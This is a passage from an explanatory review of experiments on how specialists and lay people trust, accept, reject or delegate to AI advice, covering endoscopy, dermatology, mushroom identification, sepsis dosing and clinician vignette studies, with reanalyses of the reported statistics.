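Specialists cannot always say why they reject advice. In interviews after the Barrett's experiment, endoscopists often gave no specific reason and said that the AI's suggestion "did not feel right".

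When the Barrett's experts were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 28% of the time, against 38% for the other endoscopists. One likely reason is that the experts were more confident in their own reading, whether or not they were right. Before seeing the AI's advice, the experts were only slightly more accurate, with 71% of their answers right against 68% for the others. Afterwards, they were very slightly less accurate than the others.

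The experts rated the system's usability higher than the non-experts did, and the two groups' ratings of their overall experience did not differ significantly. But of the 16 endoscopists who answered the survey, 88% recommended AI for inexperienced examiners and only 56% for Barrett's experts. Endoscopists can evidently think well of an AI and still see it as a tool for less skilled examiners. The figures for experts are uncertain, however, because the paper reports only four experts, while the number of decisions in its table is consistent with six.

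Küper and colleagues tested whether confidence weakened the link between trust and reliance, and found that it did not. They inferred the dermatologists' confidence from how close their first answers were to either end of the slider, rather than asking them directly. The test also compared dermatologists with one another, so a doctor who kept her first answer when she was sure of it and followed the advice when she was not would look average, even if her confidence decided every case. The result therefore does not rule out confidence as a reason for rejecting particular pieces of advice.

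Specialists also know why they reached their own answer but often cannot see why the AI reached a different one. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that a bare recommendation can make people more or less sure of their judgement but does not help them decide between the two answers. If so, it is unsurprising that experts fall back on what they know. The dermatologists, who saw only a position on a slider, did correct fewer of their mistakes than the endoscopists, who saw a heat map over the suspicious area. But the tasks, doctors and scoring all differed, so the heat map may not explain the difference.

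Evidence is mixed on whether explanations make specialists accept more good advice, as they should if missing reasons were the main obstacle. Explanations raised the chess experts' trust, but arrows did not significantly raise the radiologists' acceptance of correct advice. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) found that experts' trust tended to depend on how well an explanation matched their own knowledge, while lay people's trust tended to depend on how accurately it represented the model's workings. A valid but unfamiliar explanation might therefore fail to persuade the specialist who most needs it.

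A further reason may be that specialists have seen the system fail. The two X-ray experiments used the same cases, but only the 2021 participants also saw wrong advice, which allows a rough test. Gaube and colleagues compared the ratings both samples gave to correct advice without arrows. AI-labelled advice received an average rating of 4.96 in 2021 and 5.28 in 2023, while human-labelled advice received 5.28 and 5.26. Seeing some wrong advice appears to have lowered doctors' opinion of the AI's good advice but not of the human expert's.

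The researchers collected the second set of data two years later from different doctors, which weakens the comparison. Opinions of AI may have shifted in that time, although the general attitudes the researchers measured did not explain the difference. Acceptance of the correct advice did not differ significantly between the two experiments (p = 0.09), so errors may have affected the ratings more than the decisions.

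Errors probably affect specialists' trust more than novices' because specialists can recognise them. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan in which experts trusted a system less if they saw its errors before its correct answers than if they saw its correct answers first. The order made no difference to novices, who overestimated the system's accuracy even after several mistakes. The dermatologists had less information about the AI's errors. They had read that it was wrong on a fifth of cases but learned which ones only after they had finished.

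None of these experiments tests whether specialists hold back from following AI advice because they are responsible for the outcome, since no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The nearest evidence is a survey that *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites. In it, 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to biopsy a lesion they had thought benign if an AI called it malignant, and 73% said they would be no less likely to biopsy a suspicious lesion if an AI called it benign. These answers may differ from what dermatologists do in practice, but they suggest that dermatologists resist AI advice most when following it could mean missing a cancer.

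### When holding back is correct

On average, specialists seem to reject too much advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites research which found that experienced radiologists who dismissed AI advice were more likely to misdiagnose, and that professional forecasters lost accuracy by giving algorithms too little weight. But a particular rejection may still be right, since a doctor may have information the AI lacks, such as the patient's history.

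Skill can help people judge when to reject advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied players who answered questions in a competition together with an AI. The mismatch between players' trust in the AI and its actual performance, called the calibration gap, was 8% for highly skilled players and 22% for less skilled ones. In the X-ray results, radiologists also distinguished right from wrong advice much better than the other doctors did.

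The system's display can also help specialists judge its advice. In the Barrett's experiment, the heat map sometimes stayed steady on a lesion and sometimes flickered. It was steady in 82% of the cases where endoscopists changed a wrong answer to a right one, but in only 38% of those where they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Following steady markings and being suspicious of flickering ones would have prevented many of the bad changes, but also some of the good ones.

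Doctors need feedback to learn when their own judgement is better than the AI's, but they often never find out whether a diagnosis was right. A dermatologist who is right on 64% of images may therefore overestimate her accuracy, and showing her how often she is right may help more than raising her trust in the AI.

Unequal harms can also justify rejecting the AI's advice, but only when it calls a suspicious lesion benign. The AI was right and the dermatologist wrong about 2.4 times as often as the reverse. Suppose the same ratio holds for malignant and benign lesions. A dermatologist who suspects a melanoma that the AI calls benign should still order a biopsy if missing a melanoma would be more than 2.4 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Most doctors would say it is far worse than that. If the AI flags a melanoma that she does not suspect, both the odds and the harms favour following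 its advice. The policy that dermatologists described in the survey is therefore sensible, but it justifies ignoring the AI only when it calls a lesion benign. Küper and colleagues' table of decisions combines these cases with those in which the AI flags a melanoma.

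## Mushroom identification and the choice to hand over a risky decision

Doctors have at least some grounds for preferring their own judgement to an AI's, but most people who find a wild mushroom have few, because many edible species have poisonous lookalikes. Two research teams have used mushrooms to study how lay people use AI when a mistake could be fatal. One showed people the AI's answer and tested whether explanations improved their decisions. The other hid the answer and asked people whether they wanted the AI to decide for them.

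### Picking mushrooms with an app

In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) sent 410 people on a virtual mushroom hunt. Participants had to pick only edible mushrooms for a stew. For each photograph, a fictitious phone app called Forestly listed the most likely species, with the probability and edibility of each. A real image classifier produced these predictions, and the researchers made sure that some were wrong. Participants judged whether each mushroom was edible, decided whether to pick it and rated their trust in the app.

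Half of the participants also saw two explanations of each prediction. A heat map highlighted the parts of the photograph that most influenced the classifier's prediction. Next to each suggested species, the app showed the classifier's closest match to the photograph among pictures of that species. Separately, half of the participants read a short lesson on how the AI worked.

People who saw the explanations made better decisions, and their trust better matched whether the app was right. The lesson had no effect on performance, and neither did knowledge of mushrooms or AI, which the researchers tested beforehand.

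People who knew about mushrooms did no better, perhaps because a photograph leaves out the smell, taste and consistency needed for a reliable identification, and all the species had lookalikes. The app also told everyone which of the suggested species were edible, so participants did not need to know that themselves.

The team repeated the experiment at an art festival in Linz, Austria, where visitors searched an artificial forest for model mushrooms and scanned them with a tablet. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the team's account of the whole project, reports results for 328 visitors (XAI means explainable AI). As in the earlier experiment, people who saw explanations made more correct decisions, but the team could not reproduce some of its earlier results on reported trust and ratings of the app. A developer who had asked the festival visitors only about their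 trust could have missed the improvement in their decisions.

### Which explanations misled people

The first two experiments always showed the heat map and the similar pictures together, so it was unclear which of them helped. Most festival visitors who talked to the team about the explanations said they had mainly looked at the similar pictures, and many seemed to find the heat maps hard to understand.

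Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, tested the explanations separately. They gave each of 501 people one of four versions of the app. One had no explanations, one had heat maps and one had similar pictures. The fourth named the visual concepts that had most influenced the classifier and marked where it had detected them in the photograph. Similar pictures improved decisions the most, while heat maps helped less than the researchers had expected.

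The effects of explanations varied from mushroom to mushroom, depending on whether the explanation made the app's answer look sound, and no single type was the misleading one. For example, a heat map that highlights only the background suggests that the classifier's answer was not based on the mushroom. Explanations of all types helped most when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong answer or trust a right one, so the danger is an explanation that makes a wrong answer look sound.

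Pictures of similar mushrooms can reassure people even when the app is wrong. If the app mistakes a poisonous mushroom for its edible lookalike, it will show a picture of the lookalike, and the two may match well. Ford and Keane describe an earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues in which an AI misread handwritten digits. People who saw similar examples judged its mistakes "less incorrect" than people who saw none did. Those participants could read the digits themselves, but someone who does not know the mushroom has little besides the pictures to judge by.

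### Twenty mushrooms and the option to delegate

In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) studied delegation among 360 people in the United States and Britain, 88.8% of whom said they knew little or nothing about identifying mushrooms.

Participants read a short guide to telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and then practised on five. For each, they saw the model's estimated probability that it was poisonous or edible, and a chart of how much each feature contributed to that estimate. About half could also change the features and see how the estimate changed. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in trust or satisfaction with the explanations, though they had expected both to be higher with the interactive version.

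In the main test, participants saw 20 new mushrooms without any explanation or prediction from the model. They could call each one "edible" or "poisonous", or delegate the decision to the model, which was right on 16 of the 20. Participants earned 15 points for a right answer, whether they or the model gave it. For a wrong answer, one group lost 25 points and the other lost 10. Participants learned immediately whether each answer was right, and the researchers had told them that their score could change their pay by up to £2.

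Participants delegated only 35% of the decisions. They were wrong 44.8% of the time when they decided for themselves, while the model was wrong on 19.67% of the decisions they gave it. The researchers drew the mushrooms from a dataset in which 55% were poisonous. If the 20 test mushrooms had the same mix, calling every mushroom poisonous would have been about as accurate as the participants' own decisions.

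People might reasonably keep a decision for themselves if they can tell when the model is likely to fail, but these participants apparently could not. The model's overall error rate was 20%, so it must have been wrong on about 20% of the mushrooms they judged themselves and about 20% of those they delegated.

### What it cost to decide alone

The expected score for a decision depends on the chance of being right and the size of the penalty:

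expected points = (chance of being right × 15) − (chance of being wrong × penalty)

With the high penalty, delegating earned about 7.1 points (0.8033 × 15 − 0.1967 × 25), while deciding alone lost about 2.9 points (0.552 × 15 − 0.448 × 25). The table gives the results for both penalties. These results use the error rates for all participants together because the paper does not report them separately for each penalty.

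| | Penalty of 25 | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating, per decision | +7.1 | +10.1 |
| Deciding alone, per decision | −2.9 | +3.8 |
| Advantage of delegating, per decision | 10.1 | 6.3 |
| Expected total when delegating 7 of 20 | 12 | 120 |
| Total when delegating all 20 | 140 | 200 |

With the high penalty, a typical participant therefore gave up more than 90% of the points available from delegating every time, compared with 40% with the low penalty.

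These totals make participants' choices look less reasonable than they were, because participants did not know the error rates when they chose. Five practice mushrooms were too few to show how accurate the model was, since a model that is right 80% of the time gets at least two out of five wrong about a quarter of the time. During the main test, participants learned more about the model only when they delegated, so someone who kept every decision could find out that she was often wrong without learning that the model was usually right.

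Some participants may have kept decisions because they trusted themselves more than the model, but Abbaspour Onari and colleagues did not ask participants to estimate their own accuracy. Some may have hoped to improve with practice. Others may have felt that they were there to classify mushrooms, or found classifying more interesting than pressing the delegate button.

### Whether trust and delegation are different things

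At the end of the test, participants rated their trust in the model again, and most now tended to trust it. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues conclude that reported trust and delegation, which they call perceived and demonstrated trust, are "two fundamentally different aspects of trust", and they argue that delegation is the better measure. The two do differ, but the experiment is weaker evidence of a gap than the researchers suggest.

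Participants gave their higher ratings after the 20 decisions, so those ratings cannot show that people who already trusted the model refused to use it. The ratings from before the test would be more useful, but the paper describes them inconsistently, in one place as a high tendency to trust the model and in another as a mixture of people leaning towards trust and towards distrust. If many leaned towards distrust, keeping most of the decisions for themselves was consistent with their ratings. The researchers do not report whether people with higher ratings before the test delegated more.

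Seeing the model do well could explain the later rise in trust. On average, participants delegated seven decisions and saw the model get between five and six of them right, while they got almost half of their own decisions wrong. Their trust may have risen during the test, and they may have delegated more towards the end. A single delegation rate for all 20 decisions would not show such a change.

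The trust and delegation scales also have no common unit. Participants rated their trust by choosing one of five statements, from "I distrust the model" to "I trust the model", which the researchers scored from −1 to 1. Delegation was the percentage of decisions participants handed to the model. A "tendency to trust" doesn't correspond to any particular percentage, because how often people delegate also depends on their self-confidence.

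Delegating is also a stricter test than accepting visible advice, because people cannot first compare the model's answer with their own. Participants who handed over a third of their decisions might have followed the model's answer much more often if they had seen it. In the student-records experiment, where people did see the answer, they agreed with the AI in 73% of cases.

The best evidence that trust and delegation are separate comes from differences between participants. According to the paper's statistics, delegation rates had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about 11 points in a test of 20 decisions, so some people delegated much more readily than others. Yet delegation was only weakly related to trust measured after the test (p = 0.035) and accounted for about 1% of the variation in it. Patton's average correlation implies a similar figure,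 2%, for trust and dependence on automation.

The researchers doubt that participants trusted the model more because they had scored well. They report a correlation of 0.18 between score and trust, with a p-value of 0.075. But with 360 participants, a correlation that size would have a p-value below 0.001. Either the calculation used something other than the 360 individual scores or one of the figures is wrong, so a good score may still have contributed to the higher trust.

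### Whether higher stakes change what people do

Neither the size of the penalty nor the type of explanation had a significant effect on delegation. A wrong answer carried the same penalty whether the participant or the model gave it, so at either penalty size the best choice was to leave the decision to whichever was more likely to be right. The lack of a penalty effect therefore does not show that people ignore risk.

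The estimate is also imprecise. The published statistics imply that delegation rates differed by about five percentage points between the two penalties, but the true difference could plausibly be as large as 11 points, or two points in the opposite direction. Everyone also faced some penalty, so the experiment could not show how adding a penalty affects delegation when people previously had nothing to lose.

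Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, compared people who could ask an AI for advice with people who could not. They asked everyone six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. They chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. In the groups with money at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining cost nothing.

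In two of the experiments, with 812 and 843 people, the money made participants ask for advice less often. Requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in the first and from 5.27 to 4.53 in the second. Among people with access to the AI, the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17% in the first and from 11% to 16% in the second. A third experiment showed the AI's answer automatically, and the share rose from 7% to 14%, so participants must have rejected more of the wrong advice.

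The researchers did not record whether people looked up the answers elsewhere, which the money might have encouraged. But in the last two experiments, the money did not improve accuracy among people without access to the AI. If it had led people to search the internet more, that group should have improved too.

In the first of these experiments, having money at stake changed how often people asked the AI but did not clearly change how confident they were in their answers. Among those with access to the AI, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 without money at stake and 73.5 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

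Using the AI less helped in these experiments because its advice was bad, but the same caution makes results worse when the AI is better than the alternative. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023), Filiz, Judek and colleagues had students choose between an algorithm that succeeded 70% of the time and a human expert who succeeded 60% of the time. The tasks ranged from recommending recipes to reading medical scans. Students avoided the algorithm more often as the consequences became more serious, although the researchers had expected people to think harder about serious decisions and so choose it more often.

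Because recipes and medical scans differ in many ways besides their consequences, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, gave 150 students the same business decision and changed only how much it mattered to the company. When little was at stake, 82.67% chose the algorithm, compared with 69.33% when a failure could threaten the company's survival. The difference is of borderline significance (p = 0.056) and came entirely from the 99 business students, among whom the share choosing the human expert rose from 12% to 36%. Among the other 51 students, that share fell from 30% to 21%. The students earned €1 for a success in both versions, so the stakes were higher only for the imaginary company.

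An experiment with a harder visual task suggests the opposite. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose an invented disease in X-rays of imaginary creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 cases. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and participants could earn a £1.50 bonus. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, the bonus was £4.50 and participants needed higher accuracy to keep it. The high-stakes group took longer over each case and more often gave the same final answer as the AI when it was wrong, but was no more accurate overall. Both groups reported the same median trust in the AI.

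Johnson suggests that people under pressure may defer to the AI when they cannot check their own judgement. The evidence for this is thin. The sample was small and the difference in overreliance was borderline. A stricter measure, which counted only cases where participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Both groups also rated the importance of the diagnoses at a median of five out of five, so the high-stakes version may not have felt much more serious.

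According to the paper's summary, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took. Its statistical model does not support this for the high-stakes group, where the estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct first answer.

| | How the stakes rose | Use of the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
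| Abbaspour Onari and colleagues | Penalty of 25 points instead of 10 | No clear change in delegation | Each bad choice cost more |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 10 cents won or lost per answer | 8 to 12 percentage points fewer requests for advice | More correct answers |
| Filiz and colleagues (2026) | Company's survival at risk in the story | 13 percentage points fewer chose the algorithm | Lower chance of success |
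| Johnson | Larger bonus and a life-threatening disease | More wrong advice accepted | No gain in accuracy |

Higher stakes thus seem to make people somewhat warier of AI when they can choose whether to consult it, whether or not the wariness is warranted. There is little evidence that higher stakes help people tell good advice from bad. The effects are also modest, and all of them were measured using small payments or imaginary harm.

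### The option to leave the mushroom alone

The scoring in the delegation experiment was a poor substitute for the risk of poisoning. Nobody could get hurt, and calling an edible mushroom poisonous carried the same penalty as calling a poisonous one edible. Outside the experiment, the second mistake can be fatal, while the first only means less to eat. Delegating every decision to the model was the best strategy in the game, but a model that is wrong a fifth of the time is too unreliable to rely on when choosing which mushrooms to eat.

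A real mushroom picker who is unsure can leave the mushroom alone, but participants could not skip one. With a 25-point penalty for a wrong answer, answering gains points on average only if the chance of being right is above 62.5% (25 / 40). Participants who decided alone were right 55.2% of the time, so they would have scored higher on average by skipping those mushrooms for zero points, if the game had allowed it.

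AI advice can help people recognise when to do nothing. Elder et al., in *Knowing When to Pass*, found that this was the main value of AI recommendations in a betting task, although participants gave them too little weight. But an AI that always offers an answer may have the opposite effect. In Marcoccia and colleagues' second experiment with money at stake, participants without the AI declined to answer 41% of the time, compared with only 8% for those who could consult it. Participants without the AI lost an average of about half a cent per question, while those with it lost about six cents.

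## Clinicians' ratings of AI advice compared with their decisions

Two experiments recorded clinicians' opinions of an AI adviser separately from what they did with its advice. In one, intensive-care doctors rated the adviser poorly but still changed their prescriptions after seeing its suggestions. In the other, nurses and physicians trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, but accepted half of the wrong ones.

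### Doses for patients with sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall too low. Doctors treat it with fluid through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of both for the next hour. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed for 12 patients, whose data came from real hospital records.

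For some patients, the doctors saw only the patient's data. For others, they also saw either a chart of the doses other doctors had given similar patients or the doses suggested by the AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 people with sepsis. In a fourth condition, they saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation that listed the five measurements that best showed why the system had grouped this patient with certain earlier ones. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how far each kind of information shifted the dose.

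| Information added to the patient's data | Shift in fluid dose (ml/h) | Shift in vasopressor dose (mcg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's suggestions changed what doctors prescribed, and the explanation did not add to the effect. The size of the effect is less certain. The shifts are absolute values, so a dose 50 ml/h higher or lower counts as 50, and random differences between doctors would produce a positive figure even if the information had no effect. In the condition with other doctors' doses, the measured shift was 70 ml/h, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.87). The AI's true effect is therefore probably well below 90 ml/h.

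Afterwards, the doctors rated how useful the explanations were on a scale from 1 to 5. Consultants, the most senior doctors, gave an average of 1.97, and doctors in training gave 2.22. Some commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. The doctors were also not keen to use an AI system for sepsis prescriptions, and rated their likelihood of doing so at 2.16 and 2.55 on average.

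Doctors rated the explanations as unhelpful, which fits their prescriptions quite well, since the explanations made no difference to the doses. Their reluctance to use such a system is better evidence of a gap between opinion and behaviour, because they had just changed their doses in response to one.

Doctors who found the explanations more useful did not prescribe doses closer to the explained suggestions. Attitudes to AI, measured beforehand, accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how close the doses came to the AI's. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of judging explanations by what clinicians report about them. However, they measured adherence as the distance between the doctor's dose and the AI's. Like an agreement rate, this measure includes coincidental matches, so it may have hidden a modest link between what doctors reported and how closely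 they followed the AI.

Two related experiments found the same mismatch with explanations that clinicians liked. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), the same research group had 19 doctors wear eye-tracking glasses while they treated a mannequin. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of particular types of explanation did not match how often they looked at each type. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues studied 24 intensive-care clinicians who used a version of the AI Clinician. Listing the measurements behind a suggestion raised its usefulness rating by 0.83 points out of seven. But the clinicians chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time with or without an explanation, compared with 33% when they had not seen its suggestion. Each condition had 24 decisions, so the difference between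 33% and 42% is two decisions.

### Influence without an agreed right dose

Researchers can measure overreliance only if they know which advice was wrong, and for sepsis doses there is no agreed correct answer. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's international *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours. If too little blood is still reaching the patient's organs, they suggest either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital, and rate the evidence for this as low in certainty.

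Suppose a doctor would have prescribed 100 ml/h, but sees an AI suggestion of 250 and prescribes 190, moving 60% of the way to the advice. If the best dose was 200, the advice reduced her error from 100 ml/h to 10. If the best dose was 100, the advice led her to prescribe 90 ml/h too much. The shift is the same in both cases, so the experiment with 86 doctors can show that the AI influenced them but not whether they overrelied on it.

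In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with six patients each. The AI suggested reasonable doses for four of the patients and, for the other two, extreme overdoses or underdoses that nearly every specialist would call dangerous. The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its suggested dose automatically. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe suggestions and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe suggestions rises to 92% if it includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion.

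These doctors were good at catching extreme errors, but the researchers did not test more ordinary ones, such as a dose that is moderately too high, which would be harder to notice. It is also unclear whether stopping 29% of the safe suggestions was underreliance, because a safe dose is not necessarily the best one.

Another solution is to have experts grade every possible treatment in advance. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked five specialists to do this for six difficult cases. They then gave the cases to 228 critical-care doctors, who chose from 14 to 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressors. Doctors without advice chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time. Those who saw a single recommended treatment did so 56.3% of the time, although always following the recommendation would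 have given only 31.8%. (The difference between 47.1% and 56.3% could be due to chance.)

The grades showed overreliance that measuring the AI's influence alone would have missed. Seeing the recommendation raised the share of doctors who chose exactly that treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. But when the advice was poor, many doctors chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluid with a different vasopressor plan. These neighbouring treatments were top-rated far more often than treatments further from the advice. Recording only whether doctors followed the AI would have counted these choices as rejections, even though the advice may have helped the doctors reach a better plan.

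The 24 clinicians in the 2023 experiment also adapted advice in this way. Half of them regularly accepted one part of a suggestion and changed or delayed another. One who had planned to give fluid was willing to follow the AI's advice to give a vasopressor because the choice was "a coin toss anyway". Doctors can thus give the AI's advice some weight without trusting it much when they choose a dose, but not when they can only accept or reject a recommendation.

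### Lower trust in wrong advice that people still accepted

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) studied such a yes/no choice in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. In their study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each judged 21 short, fictional cases of common illnesses in adults. Each case came with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, which were right in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11.

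For each case, participants accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation. On the same screen, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. The researchers averaged the three ratings into a trust score. Participants then learned whether the AI had been right, and they gained 10 points for a good decision or lost 10 for a bad one.

Trust scores were 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, after adjusting for factors such as case difficulty. Participants still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%). They rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16.5%), although this figure includes some missing answers. The first wrong recommendation came after four right ones. Its average trust score was about 3.5, below the middle of the scale, yet 28 of the 68 participants accepted it.

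Choudhury and colleagues suggest three reasons why people might accept a recommendation they do not fully trust. It may look plausible, it may save them the effort of reaching their own decision, or they may have no easy way to check it. The researchers did not test these reasons, but all three are likely in an experiment like this one. Participants had only a short description of the patient and could not order a test or ask a colleague. They could accept a diagnosis if it seemed to fit, but had to work through the case themselves to be confident that it was wrong.

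A yes/no choice can also hide doubt. Medicine has a standard way to describe how a doctor turns an uncertain belief into a decision, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) set out in *The threshold model revisited*. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease should treat if its probability is above a threshold, which depends on the benefit of treating a sick patient and the harm of treating a healthy one. The same reasoning applies to advice. A user should accept a recommendation if she thinks the chance that it is right is higher than:

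threshold = harm of accepting wrong advice / (harm of accepting wrong advice + harm of rejecting right advice)

In this experiment, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice lost participants the same number of points, so the threshold for accepting advice was a 50% chance that it was right. A nurse who thinks one recommendation is 90% likely to be right and another 55% likely should accept both, even though her trust ratings for the two may be far apart. If accepting wrong advice did four times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the threshold would be 80% and she should reject the second recommendation.

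Clinicians accept a plausible error because it seems likely enough to be right, and when the advice is difficult to check, they never correct that first impression. In an exploratory analysis, the difference in trust between right and wrong recommendations was smaller for cases that participants found harder, as one would expect if they had more trouble spotting errors in those cases.

The threshold account explains how people could accept advice they trust less, but the published averages do not prove that participants did so. Suppose every acceptance came with a trust score of 5.3 and every rejection with a score of 3.0. With the acceptance rates above, trust would average 4.92 for right recommendations and 4.15 for wrong ones. The difference of 0.77 would match the experiment, even though everyone accepted only advice they trusted. Researchers would have to compare trust scores and decisions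 case by case to find out whether individual participants accepted advice they distrusted, and Choudhury and colleagues do not report that comparison. They also caution that their averages do not show that participants recognised the errors they accepted.

### How well participants told right advice from wrong

Participants accepted 83.5% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones. Someone who could not tell them apart would accept both at the same rate, and someone who always could would accept all the right recommendations and none of the wrong ones. Signal detection theory separates this ability from a general readiness to accept advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI advice by treating accepted right advice as hits and accepted wrong advice as false alarms.

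The ability to tell them apart, called d′ ("d-prime"), is:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For these clinicians, d′ is 0.98 − 0, or about 1. Under the usual assumptions, someone with this ability, shown a right and a wrong recommendation side by side, would pick the right one about 75% of the time, which is well above guessing but far from reliable. The radiologists in the 2021 X-ray experiment accepted the same share of wrong advice as these clinicians but about 90% of right advice, so they distinguished the two somewhat better.

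Clinicians seem to have distinguished right from wrong advice better in their decisions than in their trust ratings. Their trust was only 0.42 standard deviations lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones. If they had all accepted advice above the same trust score, and that cutoff had led them to accept half of the wrong recommendations, they would have accepted only about two-thirds of the right ones, rather than 83.5%. This comparison is rough because people use rating scales differently and the trust figure is adjusted for difficulty. Still, it counts against the idea that clinicians clearly recognised the errors when rating the advice but ignored them when deciding.

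Participants accepted 66% of all recommendations, although only 48% were right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines overreliance as too lenient a threshold for accepting advice, given the stakes. The same theory can be used to estimate how participants would have done with a stricter threshold but the same ability to spot errors.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
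|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Reject everything | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| Participants | 84% | 50% | 66% |
| Best threshold for earning points (estimate) | 65% | 28% | 69% |

Participants did much better than they would have by always accepting or always rejecting the advice. A stricter threshold for accepting advice would have nearly halved their overreliance, but they would also have rejected many more correct recommendations, so the share of correct decisions would have risen by only three percentage points. Their limited ability to spot errors reduced their accuracy more than their leniency did.

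Leniency would matter more if accepting a wrong recommendation did more harm than rejecting a right one. If it did four times the harm, participants would do best to ignore an adviser this inaccurate almost entirely, accepting only about 15% of its right recommendations and 2% of its wrong ones.

Other experiments have found people much less willing to accept advice. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such as identifying skin cancer and fake videos. When the AI disagreed with someone's own judgement, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases where the AI was right and 20% where it was wrong. Unlike Choudhury and colleagues' 50%, these rates exclude cases where the person already agreed with the AI.

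### Missing answers and an unusually poor adviser

Choudhury and colleagues had no record of whether the participant accepted or rejected the recommendation in 50 cases, all from the half of the participants who had 45 seconds per case. They counted the missing answers as rejections, reasoning that someone who trusted a recommendation enough to act on it would have accepted it in time. The table shows how much this choice could affect the results.

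| How the 50 missing answers are counted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| As rejections | 16.5% | 50.0% |
| Left out | 13.1% | 51.7% |
| As acceptances | 12.6% | 53.2% |

Overreliance is at least 50% however the answers are counted, but underreliance could be almost a quarter lower than the main figure.

The missing answers do not look like rejections. If participants had failed to answer because they distrusted the advice, more answers should be missing for wrong recommendations, but in the timed group answers were missing for 7.6% of right recommendations and 6.4% of wrong ones. It also seems unlikely that participants ran out of time, because the accept-or-reject question came before the trust questions, and they answered all of those. They may have skipped the first question, or the software may have failed to record their answers. Their trust scores in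 those 50 cases could show whether they were leaning towards accepting or rejecting the advice.

Like the questionnaire in the ship experiment, the trust score partly measures acceptance, because it includes a question about how likely participants were to act on the recommendation. The study may therefore understate the gap between trust and decisions. Participants also gave their ratings after making their decision, so some may have chosen ratings that justified it.

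It is also unclear how far the results apply to clinicians at work. Participants came from a commercial survey panel and reported their own profession, which nobody checked against a licence or with an employer. The panel company screened for fraud, but a few participants may not have been clinicians. Most of the nurses would not normally make the final diagnosis in cases like these. The language model GPT-4 drafted the cases using a 2010 textbook as its reference, and one physician reviewed them. Nurses and physicians did not differ clearly in trust, but the study included only nine physicians, too few to establish whether the two groups differ.

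The study's main limitation is the adviser's low accuracy. It was right only 47.6% of the time, which a hospital would not knowingly accept in a diagnostic tool. Participants could have learned from the feedback how inaccurate it was, but its first four recommendations were right and may have given them a good first impression.

Suppose a more accurate AI were right in 90 of 100 cases and participants still accepted 83.5% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. They would reject about 15 right recommendations and accept 5 wrong ones, so they would decide correctly in about 80 cases, compared with 90 if they accepted everything. These numbers are only an illustration, because people would probably accept more advice from a better adviser. But clinicians who seem too trusting of a poor adviser could, with a good one, make more errors by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice.

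## Incorrect explanations and the wrong advice they support

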